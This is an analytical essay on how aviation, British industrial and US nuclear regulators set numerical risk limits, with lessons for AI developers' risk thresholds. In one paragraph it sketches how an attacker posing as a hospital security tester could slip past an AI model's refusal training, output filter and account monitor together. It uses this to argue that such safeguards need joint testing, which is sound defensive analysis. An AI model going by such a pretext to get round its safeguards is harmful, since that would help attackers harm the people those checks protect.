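Regulators decided to control how manufacturers develop software. The industry standard, DO-178C, sets five design assurance levels based on how bad the consequences would be if the software failed. The level determines how rigorous the development must be. Rushby's *Explaining Certification* describes the objectives at each level, which include documenting the requirements and tracing them through to the code. For more critical software, people other than the developers must check more of the work.

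| Worst effect of a failure | Limit on the failure condition, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths | $10^{-9}$ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | $10^{-7}$ | B | 69 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | $10^{-5}$ | C | 62 |

The counts of objectives come from Rapita Systems, a company that sells software testing tools, which lists them next to the failure rates. The rates apply to failure conditions of the aircraft, and no one has shown that meeting the objectives produces them, so the table doesn't establish that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Level A allows a hundredth of the failure rate of Level B but adds only two objectives, along with more independent checks.

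Littlewood and Strigini objected to this arrangement in 1993. They argued that regulators require a very low probability of failure, and because nobody can prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They added that if the limit came from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, it should cover every kind of failure, including design mistakes. A fault tree that leaves out software errors can give a failure probability below the limit even when the aircraft's actual probability of failure is above it.

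A good development record isn't enough to show that the next product will be reliable enough. Suppose a company has used the same methods for ten products, and all ten proved as reliable as required. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion of the methods should still assign a 1 in 12 chance to the next product falling short. They consider even this optimistic, since the new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

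Defenders of the standard reply that certification has to rest on something other than measurement because such low rates cannot be measured. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that others have used their argument to make this case. The safety record is a better defence. Airliners have depended on software for decades, and the FAA judges that its combination of fail-safe design, calculation and qualitative guidance has worked.

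The record doesn't show how much the software levels contributed, since redundancy and pilots also prevent accidents. It also has serious exceptions, including two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what Boeing had designed it to do, so fewer coding errors would not have prevented the crashes. Congress responded with a law in 2020, and the FAA's current circular accordingly puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

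In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini gave a more precise account, in which good practice is evidence that a program contains no faults and so will never fail. An assessor who is 99% sure that a small program has no faults can say that the chance of it ever failing is at most 1%, no matter how long it flies. That claim is useful, but it describes the assessor's confidence, not a failure rate. They also complained that the industry had collected little hard evidence on how well its recommended practices work, which makes the 99% hard to justify.

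Not all software needs the exemption. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Faster computers have also made very long simulated tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the results are only as trustworthy as the simulator and the program that checks the answers.

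### What an AI developer could borrow

The derivation of the aviation limit is public and short enough for outsiders to dispute. Someone who thinks that a modern aircraft has 300 catastrophic failure conditions can recalculate the limit in a minute. An AI developer could publish a similar derivation for attacks on hospitals. It would start from the present rate of deadly attacks and end with the share of the allowed increase assigned to each route of attack. Some steps would be arbitrary, as in aviation, but outsiders could see which ones. They might still question the developer's right to choose them. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in aviation and other high-risk industries.

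The aviation limit applies to each flight hour. A limit for AI could apply to each conversation, each user per year or each release, and the choice can make a lax limit look strict. At a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations, a service with a billion conversations a day would expect a catastrophe every day. A developer should therefore convert its limit into a total, as Littlewood and Strigini did for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft. It would also need a severity scale that goes higher than aviation's, where the worst category covers everything from two deaths up, because an AI-assisted biological attack could kill far more people than any plane crash.

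Developers who describe their risk limits in words rather than numbers can cite aviation regulators' treatment of software as a precedent, but following it would take more than saying that their risks are hard to quantify. The regulators explained what they could not measure, kept numbers for the parts they could, and required specific practices that become stricter as the possible harm grows. An AI company that did the same would have to identify which part of its risk estimate is unreliable and what evidence takes its place. It would also have to state exactly what that evidence is meant to show, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends for any claim that software is dependable.

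AI lacks much of what makes the aviation system work. An aircraft type can fly for decades with modest changes, so its service record remains relevant, but AI companies replace their best models within months. The British regulators could start from a known accident rate, which AI developers don't have. Aviation's calculations also leave out sabotage, while deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of AI.

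Independence between safeguards may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Suppose a developer has three safeguards against requests for help with hacking: the model's training to refuse, a filter on its answers and a monitor that reviews accounts. Each misses 1 harmful request in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three miss one request in a billion, the same figure as the aviation limit. But an attacker who poses convincingly as a hospital's security tester might get past all three with the same story, so the true rate could be close to 1 in 1,000. The developer would have to test the safeguards together. Even then, 3,000 failed attacks in a row would show only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 succeed, provided that real attackers are no more inventive than the testers.

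## British industrial safety: tolerable risk and reasonable cost

A British company must keep reducing a risk even after it falls below the regulator's limit, until the next safeguard would cost far more than it is worth. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, developed this approach for nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of nuclear risk. HSE did so in 1988 and received comments from 24 organisations and individuals, according to Hansard (1988), the parliamentary record. It then revised the guidelines as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992).

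HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme to workplace hazards in general. The document is still in force. HSE (2025) is moving it to new web pages and does not intend to change its principles.

### Three bands of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk if they are willing to live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and still want it reduced where possible. Tolerable risks therefore form a middle band between those HSE rules out and those it doesn't usually require anyone to reduce further.

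| Band | Worker's chance of death per year | Chance of death per year for a member of the public | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Over 1 in 1,000 | Over 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop |
| Tolerable | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | Make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Under 1 in a million | Under 1 in a million | Keep up its precautions and add any that are reasonably practicable |

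The limits are guidelines, and HSE allows exceptions. For example, emergency crews may take an intolerable risk for a short time while saving lives.

In 2001, HSE explained the ethics behind the bands. The upper limit rests on equity, the idea that everyone has a right to a minimum level of protection, however much other people gain. Below that limit, decisions rest mainly on utility, so the company compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents. In all three bands, HSE also expects companies to follow good practice in their industry.

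HSE combined these ideas because each works badly alone. A pure equity rule tends to make regulators plan for unrealistic worst cases. Pure cost-benefit analysis sets no limit on the risk one person may have to bear. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology would require furniture factories to be as clean as drug factories.

### How HSE chose the limits for individuals

HSE based its limit for workers on the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. In 1992, it judged that about 1 in 1,000 per year was the highest risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced a higher risk.

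The limit for the public is ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000. HSE gave little argument for the factor of ten, though it observed that people want the risks imposed on them to be far smaller than the ones they choose. It also pointed out that 1 in 10,000 was the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. By 1999 that risk had fallen to 1 in 16,800, but HSE had not changed the limit.

HSE based the lower boundary, a 1 in a million chance of death per year, on a risk that people ignore. It is about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home, which does not lead anyone to change their ordinary behaviour. In 2001, HSE added that the average person's total risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 per year, so an extra 1 in a million makes very little difference.

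These comparisons show that people put up with certain risks, not that they would agree to them. A miner may have had no better job to go to. A driver gets something in return for the danger of the roads, while someone living beside a chemical plant may get nothing. HSE acknowledged in 1992 that two equal risks can mean different things to people who dread one of them more or have less choice about it.

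The numbers also depend on what industry can achieve. Michael Barnes, who reported on a later inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for every industry but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which could meet it. HSE is similarly strict about new housing near chemical plants, because refusing permission for a house costs much less than making an existing plant safer.

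HSE said the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,000 in construction. Most companies are therefore already in the tolerable band, where their duties depend on cost.

### One decision about cost

The test of cost comes from a 1949 case, Edwards v. National Coal Board. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safeguard only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. An owner must therefore still adopt a safeguard that costs slightly more than its benefits are worth.

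HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* has the example of a chemical plant that could explode. The chance is 1 in 100,000 per year and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance over its lifetime is about 1 in 4,000. The benefit of removing this risk is the value of all the deaths and injuries in the explosion, divided by 4,000:

| Harm | People affected | Value of preventing one case (2003) | Expected benefit |
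|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

On average, removing the risk prevents 0.005 deaths. HSE then multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor. It considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

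Suppose a safeguard would remove the risk for £60,000 (this price and the next are invented). The cost is 6.5 times the benefit, so the company has to buy the safeguard unless it can justify a smaller factor. At £200,000, the cost would be about 22 times the benefit, and the company could apparently refuse.

But HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If explosions are three times as likely as the company thinks, the benefit is about £27,900, and the £200,000 safeguard costs only about seven times that. The company would have to either show that its estimate of 1 in 100,000 was already cautious or pay for the safeguard.

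The value HSE places on preventing a death comes from road safety. In 2001, when the figure was about £1 million, HSE explained that it meant an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. HSE doubled the value for deaths from cancer. In the late 1980s, the Department of Transport chose a road safety value at the bottom of the range researchers had found, because it did not want to depart too far from the one it already used.

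There is no formula for the disproportion factor. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from figures it gave to the Sizewell inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The factor rises with the risk, so a company near the upper limit has to spend much more for the same reduction in risk than one near the lower limit.

### The limit on large accidents

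HSE based its limit on societal risk on the case of Canvey Island, an area of homes and petrochemical plants on the Thames. After its survey of the island led to safety improvements, HSE estimated the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 deaths or serious injuries at about 1 in 5,000 per year. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable.

HSE based a general limit on this judgement. Since 2001 it has proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years at a single major industrial site. In 1992, HSE had also compared Canvey with the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding. The barrier's specification required that, each year, the chance of a tide too high for the barrier be less than 1 in 1,000.

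A government advisory committee on dangerous substances used Canvey to set a limit, described by HSE in 1992, of 1 in 5,000 per year for accidents that kill 500 people. The 2001 limit has the same frequency but applies to accidents that kill 50. When it set this limit, HSE cited Canvey and the committee's endorsement but did not explain why it had lowered the number of deaths.

### The slope as a choice about disasters

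The British limit is a single point, so extending it to larger or smaller accidents requires a slope. The advisory committee chose a slope of −1 on the F-N curve, the risk-neutral case ($\alpha = 1$) in the formula given earlier. The Dutch limit for industrial installations has $\alpha = 2$, and the Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues cite follows the same line. Drawing the British line through the 2001 point gives the following limits:

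| Deaths in one accident | British limit, per year | Dutch limit, per year | Dutch limit is stricter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | 10,000 times |

The gap widens because the Dutch line is steeper. The British line allows 0.01 expected deaths per year from an accident that kills exactly 10 people, and the same from one that kills exactly 1,000. The Dutch line allows 0.0001 from the smaller accident and only 0.000001 from the larger. Dutch regulators therefore give a death in the larger accident 100 times as much weight as a death in the smaller one.

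Accident records cannot show which slope is right. In its 1992 document, HSE recognised that people take one accident with many victims more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a disaster also disrupts society and raises questions about who is accountable. That supports a steep slope. But if only the number of deaths matters, a regulator that spends heavily on preventing rare disasters may save fewer people than one that spends the same money on preventing common accidents.

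A regulator could also keep the neutral slope and count the disruption separately. HSE wanted to do this in principle, by adding up deaths, economic losses and political damage, but found no reliable way to calculate the total. The choice matters more for larger disasters, so it is especially important for anyone extending such a line to AI catastrophes. At a million deaths, the British and Dutch lines would differ by a factor of ten million.

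Other countries differ even more. *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) surveys the yearly limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The British limits for transporting dangerous substances are at the lax end, with one in 10,000 unacceptable and one in a million acceptable. The Swiss environment office is at the strict end, with limits of one in a billion and one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Britain can therefore accept a risk a thousand times higher than one that Switzerland rules out.

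Some of this gap may arise because one limit covers a national transport network and the other a single tunnel. The Dutch and British also use their limits differently. Dutch authorities can accept a risk above the limit if they give reasons, while a British company whose risk is below it still has to pass the ALARP test. Limits on individual risk are closer together. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* gives 1 in 10,000 for large British plants, 1 in 100,000 for existing Dutch facilities and 1 in a million for new ones.

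### When the numbers run out

HSE handles uncertainty mostly by making cautious assumptions. For instance, inspectors assessing the radiation from a nuclear plant may imagine a child who never leaves the nearest house. HSE also added an allowance for what it could not calculate. In 1988 it put the chance of an uncontrolled release of radioactivity at about 1 in a million per year, then widened this to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 because the calculation left out much of the potential for human error.

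If the likelihood of an accident is very uncertain, HSE assumes that the accident will happen and bases its decision on how bad the consequences would be. This avoids a made-up probability, but it removes one of the two figures that an ALARP calculation needs.

HSE sets numerical limits only for risks of death, and relies on verbal descriptions and required practices for other risks. It supports the ban on 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure is very difficult to control and safer alternatives exist. Public concern can also outweigh a low estimated risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low.

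### Criticisms and replies

Vagueness is the most common complaint. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors that the disproportion must always be gross, but acknowledges that the guidelines do not define "gross". UKOPA (2025), an association of pipeline operators, has published comments from 2004 that ask when HSE expects a cost-benefit analysis and complain that the disproportion factor has been renamed again.

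HSE replied in 1992 that neither regulators nor companies had asked the courts for a fixed factor, because both saw the drawbacks of regulating by arbitrary numbers. It added that the cost of extra safety usually jumps at some point, which makes it fairly easy to see where to stop. Good practice settles most of the remaining cases. This is a reasonable defence in an old industry, but HSE itself expects good practice to be missing where a hazard is new or poorly studied. An AI developer that promised to make its risks "as low as reasonably practicable" would have much less to measure itself against.

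Critics also disagree about whether the test demands too much caution or too little. Some critics cited by Koessler and colleagues say that ALARP makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation, and TU Delft likewise points out that rules can be too strict as well as too lenient. HSE itself describes gross disproportion as a deliberate bias towards safety.

The opposite worry is that companies will use cost as an excuse. HSE has admitted that it depends partly on industry for estimates of cost, and that these may be exaggerated. It has several rules against this:

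- A company cannot plead that it is unable to afford a safeguard.
- It must subtract any savings the safeguard brings, such as less damage to the plant.
- It cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective.

These rules do less to guard against underestimates of the risk. In the chemical plant example, the company would have to spend at most £93,000 to prevent an explosion that would kill 20 people, a limit that is low only because the explosion is so unlikely. If the true chance were 100 times higher, the limit would be £9.3 million. A company that underestimates the risk can therefore avoid an expensive safeguard without exaggerating its cost.

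The basis for the limit on large accidents is harder to defend. A single decision about Canvey Island became the standard for sites all over Britain, and it supported two limits that differed by a factor of ten. HSE concedes that the limit may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, and defends the method as a helpful tool "in the absence of much else". Its better argument is that Canvey received extensive scrutiny, from public inquiries to debates in Parliament. Ministers who answered to voters decided that the risk was just tolerable at a particular place, whose dangers HSE had studied in detail. A company that borrowed the figure of 1 in 5,000 for a different technology could not claim that anyone had made that decision about its own risks.

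## American nuclear power: safety goals and the handling of uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its limits on nuclear risk on the dangers that people living near a plant already face. It set two numerical goals in 1986, seven years after the Three Mile Island accident, and has not changed them since. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

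*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an NRC history of the goals, gives the annual equivalents. The background risks below follow from those figures.

| Cause of death | Background risk per year | Goal: 0.1% of that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | About 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| Cancer | About 2 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |

The goal for prompt deaths is 200 times stricter than the British upper limit for the public. However, the NRC uses its goals to judge whether its regulations are adequate, not to decide whether to license a particular plant.

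The NRC chose 0.1% because it was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason for concern. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Others also compared nuclear risk with everyday risk, but the comparison still required them to decide how large an addition was acceptable, and they arrived at different numbers. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed limiting a neighbour's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 per year. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000.

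The goals cover only deaths, although NRC staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that contaminated land can be a major loss to society. The 1983 trial version excluded sabotage because the NRC had no basis for measuring the risk. Both numerical goals limit individual risk, so a plant beside a city has to meet the same goals as one in a desert. In 1980, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had proposed separate limits on societal risk, with extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once.

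### Limits that a plant can calculate

To compare a plant with the goals directly, an analyst would have to estimate how much radioactive material each accident releases, where it goes and how many people it kills. The NRC therefore uses two measures that stop earlier in the chain of events:

- Core damage frequency is how often the reactor core overheats so badly that its contents could harm the public if they escaped. The limit is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and it stands in for the cancer goal.
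- Large early release frequency is how often radioactive material escapes quickly, before measures such as evacuation can protect the people nearby. The limit is 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, and it stands in for the goal on prompt deaths.

NRC staff set the limit on releases by using existing risk assessments to work out what frequency would meet the goal on prompt deaths. The core damage limit has a looser basis. The Atomic Industrial Forum had proposed the same number so that an accident like Three Mile Island would happen only once every several decades across all American reactors. A fleet of 100 reactors, each exactly at the limit, would average one such accident per century. The NRC included the number in its trial goals, dropped it from the 1986 version and endorsed it again in 1990 as a benchmark.

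In 1986 the NRC also proposed another stand-in for its safety goals, that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years per reactor, but it did not define the term. By 1993 its staff had concluded that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the goals, and the NRC stopped trying to define the term. A badly chosen stand-in can thus change the level of acceptable risk without anyone deciding to. Capability thresholds for AI carry the same danger, since they also stand in for harm.

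### A small event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment identifies what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues explain the method on behalf of the NRC in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016).

Analysts start with an event that disturbs the plant, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. They then draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. They estimate the probability of each branch, often with fault trees like those used in aviation. They multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the results for all paths that end in the same kind of harm.

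Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once every 20 years on average. Its emergency generators fail 1 time in 200. If they fail, the crew has a 90% chance of restoring power before the core overheats. If the core does overheat, there is a 10% chance that the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, fails early. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

| Path after the power cut | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
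|---|---|---|---|
| Generators work | 0.05 × 0.995 | 0.04975 | No damage |
| Generators fail, crew restores power in time | 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.9 | 0.000225 | No damage |
| Power returns too late, containment holds | 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0000225 | Core damage |
| Power returns too late, containment fails | 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0000025 | Core damage and large early release |

The last two paths give a core damage frequency of 2.5 in 100,000 per year, a quarter of the limit. The last path alone gives a large early release frequency of 2.5 in a million per year, also a quarter of its limit. A real assessment can have thousands of paths, some starting with fires, floods or earthquakes, and the analyst compares their total with the limits.

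The tree also shows which improvements would help most. Early assessments found that a complete loss of power was a major danger, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to keep the core cool for a specified time during such a loss.

Plant owners often use these assessments when they ask to change something. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) has limits for the increase in risk as well as the total:

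| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Will the NRC consider the change? |
|---|---|
| Under 1 in a million | Yes, normally without a calculation of the total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Over 1 in 100,000 | Not normally |

If the owner in the example tests its generators less often and their failure rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, the frequency of core damage rises by 5 in a million per year. The NRC would consider this change only if the plant's total core damage frequency, from all causes, were below 1 in 10,000 per year. It also expects owners to track the cumulative effect of their changes. AI developers that measure marginal risk against the latest rival model have no such check.

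### What the numbers leave uncertain

The NRC handles its three types of epistemic uncertainty (parameter, model and completeness) in different ways.

Parameter uncertainty is the easiest. Analysts replace each uncertain input with a range of values, weighted by how plausible they are, and calculate the resulting range for core damage. The NRC compares the mean of this range with its limit. Siu and colleagues give the example of an analyst who is 90% sure that the frequency is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. If the distribution is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the median is 1 in 100,000, but the high values pull the mean up to 2.7 in 100,000. The general formula is

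$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln(\text{95th percentile}/\text{median})}{1.645}$$

If the analyst were less certain, and the range extended from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the median would be the same, but the mean would be about 5 in 10,000, five times the limit. Using the mean therefore makes the test harder to pass when the analyst is less certain, provided that the analyst reports that uncertainty.

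Analysts also have to consider that one wrong estimate can affect several parts. Suppose two identical pumps have the same failure rate, which the analyst considers equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, and squaring it gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both pumps fail. But because the pumps share the same true rate, the analyst should square each possible rate first and then average the results. This gives 1.8 in 10,000, almost twice as high.

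Model uncertainty is harder to express as a distribution. In the example, the crew's chance of restoring power in time depends partly on how fast the coolant pump seals leak when they lose their cooling, and experts may disagree about how to model this. If the crew's chance is only 50% under another model, the core damage frequency rises from 2.5 in 100,000 to 12.5 in 100,000, above the limit. Changing an assumption and recalculating is called a sensitivity study. The NRC expects owners to look for alternative assumptions that would bring the result closer to unacceptable, but only those with at least as good a technical basis as the original. Owners must generally show that their proposed change still meets the guidelines under these alternatives, and can use the results to decide where to add safeguards or monitoring.

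Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the analysis omits. The first full assessment of American reactors, in 1975, covered that year's fire at the Browns Ferry plant only superficially, and analysts developed detailed fire models only afterwards. Analysts had also paid little attention to shutdown and low-power operation when a French study found, around 1990, that core damage could be about as frequent during those periods as at full power.

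A plant owner who knows that the analysis leaves out some of the plant's risk can extend the analysis, apply a stricter limit, show that the missing risk is too small to matter, or redesign the proposed change so that it does not affect that risk. These options do not help with a danger that nobody has thought of.

### Defence in depth

The NRC relies mainly on defence in depth, meaning several successive layers of protection, to guard against unforeseen dangers. A plant should withstand hazards, prevent core damage if something goes wrong, contain the radioactive material if the core is damaged, and be in a place where people can shelter or leave. The containment can hold back radiation even if the analysts did not foresee the accident that damaged the core.

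The NRC wants a reasonable balance between the layers of protection, so an owner can't make up for a neglected containment by buying excellent backup generators. For the same reason, the Advisory Committee supported a 10% limit on the chance that the containment fails after core damage. The layers also have to be independent, because a single event can cause several failures at once, as when a tsunami disabled backup power at several reactors at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011.

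The NRC wants risk estimates to be realistic and caution to come afterwards, in the decision about how much risk to accept, whereas British inspectors build caution into their assumptions. Keeping the estimate separate from the decision lets outsiders see how much caution the regulator has added. The Advisory Committee warned in 1991 that being cautious in both could lead to self-deception or wasted resources.

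### Risk-informed decisions

The NRC makes "risk-informed" decisions, in which the calculated risk is one consideration among several, rather than "risk-based" decisions, in which it would determine the outcome. The NRC expects a proposed change to comply with existing rules (unless the owner requests an exemption), preserve defence in depth, keep enough safety margin, add little or no risk, and allow the owner to monitor its effects. Only the requirement to add little or no risk depends directly on the numerical limits.

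The NRC deliberately keeps its risk limits blurry. It examines a proposal more closely as the calculated risk approaches a limit, and a plant owner whose result is slightly over the limit may argue that the calculation was too cautious or missed some benefits. This flexibility is sensible because the estimates are so uncertain, but it makes the NRC's decisions harder to predict and gives owners room to argue for the result they want.

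The NRC does not give this flexibility to owners who approve their own changes. They must treat a result above the limit as a failure and ask the NRC for any exception. AI developers usually approve their own releases, so the stricter rule is the closer precedent for them.

The NRC is still developing its methods for reviewing risk estimates. In August 2026 it asked for comments on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), which covers probabilistic assessments and other systematic ways to evaluate risk.

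### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400 and led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the probabilities of reactor accidents. Earlier estimates had been wildly inconsistent. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one official asked beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the published study for unsound comparisons of risk, incomplete data and flawed calculations.

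The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the error bounds were generally "greatly understated", according to an NRC summary. They also criticised the peer review because the study's staff had ignored or evaded some valid objections. Lewis nevertheless praised the method in an interview on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report.

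If analysts understate their uncertainty, a plant can look safer than it is, even if their median estimate is right. In the lognormal example, widening the range by a factor of ten at each end raised the mean almost twentyfold. A regulator that relies on the mean therefore needs analysts to report honestly how uncertain they are.

The industry mostly disputed the size and direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc. calculated in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's mean was probably 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. Another industry analysis, cited in the 1981 Nuclear Technology article *WASH-1400*, concluded that the study had perhaps understated its error bounds, but not necessarily "greatly".

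In response to the review, the NRC said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, according to a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International. Some of the study's other findings proved more reliable. It had warned that small coolant leaks could contribute more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that plants were designed to survive, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a small leak through a stuck valve.

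### Predicted and observed core damage

After Fukushima, several researchers estimated the frequency of core damage by dividing the number of past accidents by the years that reactors had operated. Siu and colleagues collected these estimates and added one for the United States:

| Reactors counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World power reactors, broad count | 11 | 14,400 | 8 in 10,000 |
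| World power reactors, without doubtful cases | 6 | 15,400 | 4 in 10,000 |
| World power reactors, only accidents with the highest severity rating | 4 | 14,500 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Boiling-water reactors with Mark I or II containments, as at Fukushima | 3 | 1,900 | 2 in 1,000 |
| American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3 in 10,000 |

The first four rows count the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately. Probabilistic assessments of 61 American reactors gave much lower figures, from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000, with a median of about 5 in 100,000. The observed rates for all the world's reactors are roughly 5 to 15 times that median.

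The American record alone can't show that the assessments are wrong. At a rate of 5 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 3,840 reactor-years is about 17%, so Three Mile Island could have been bad luck. Bad luck is a harder explanation for the world record. At the same rate, 15,400 reactor-years would produce 0.8 accidents on average. There were four, counting Fukushima as one, and the chance of four or more is below 1%. Either the world's reactors have on average been more dangerous than current American ones, or the assessments are too optimistic.

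Defenders of the assessments favour the first explanation. Siu and colleagues, writing for the regulator, object that a pooled rate treats every reactor as identical and unchanging. Estimates for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and owners have made many improvements since Three Mile Island. A rate that includes Chernobyl therefore provides little evidence about a modern American plant. But they think a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

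This is a good reason not to apply the historical rate to a particular plant, but it doesn't show that the lower estimate is right. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 300 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. If every major improvement makes earlier experience irrelevant, no fleet will reach that total.

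Analysts can check the parts of a risk estimate more easily than the total. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates used for components generally agreed with operating records, as did the estimates for four of the five types of safety system that researchers compared; data for the fifth were limited. Early experts had overestimated how often accidents would begin. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, is more critical. It points to a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors that has been much less reliable in practice than analysts estimated. It also compares Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and the same operator. Analysts first estimated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, then recalculated and reduced the ratio to two.

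## Particle colliders and the first atomic test: limits on the chance of global catastrophe

Regulators of aircraft and reactors can check their risk estimates against past accidents, but nobody can do this for a disaster that would kill everyone. Physicists faced this problem before the first atomic test in 1945, and again before they switched on two large particle colliders in 2000 and 2008.

### Compton's three in a million

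During the Second World War, scientists designing the atomic bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico worried that its heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, found that his colleague Edward Teller had made unjustified assumptions and that a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely. Teller and two others then did further calculations and concluded that there was no danger, even when they assumed very high temperatures. Their report, LA-602, remained secret until 1973.

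LA-602 does not estimate the probability of a disaster. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent finds its reasoning convincing but points out that it left open a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than it had analysed. LA-602 recommended more work on the question.

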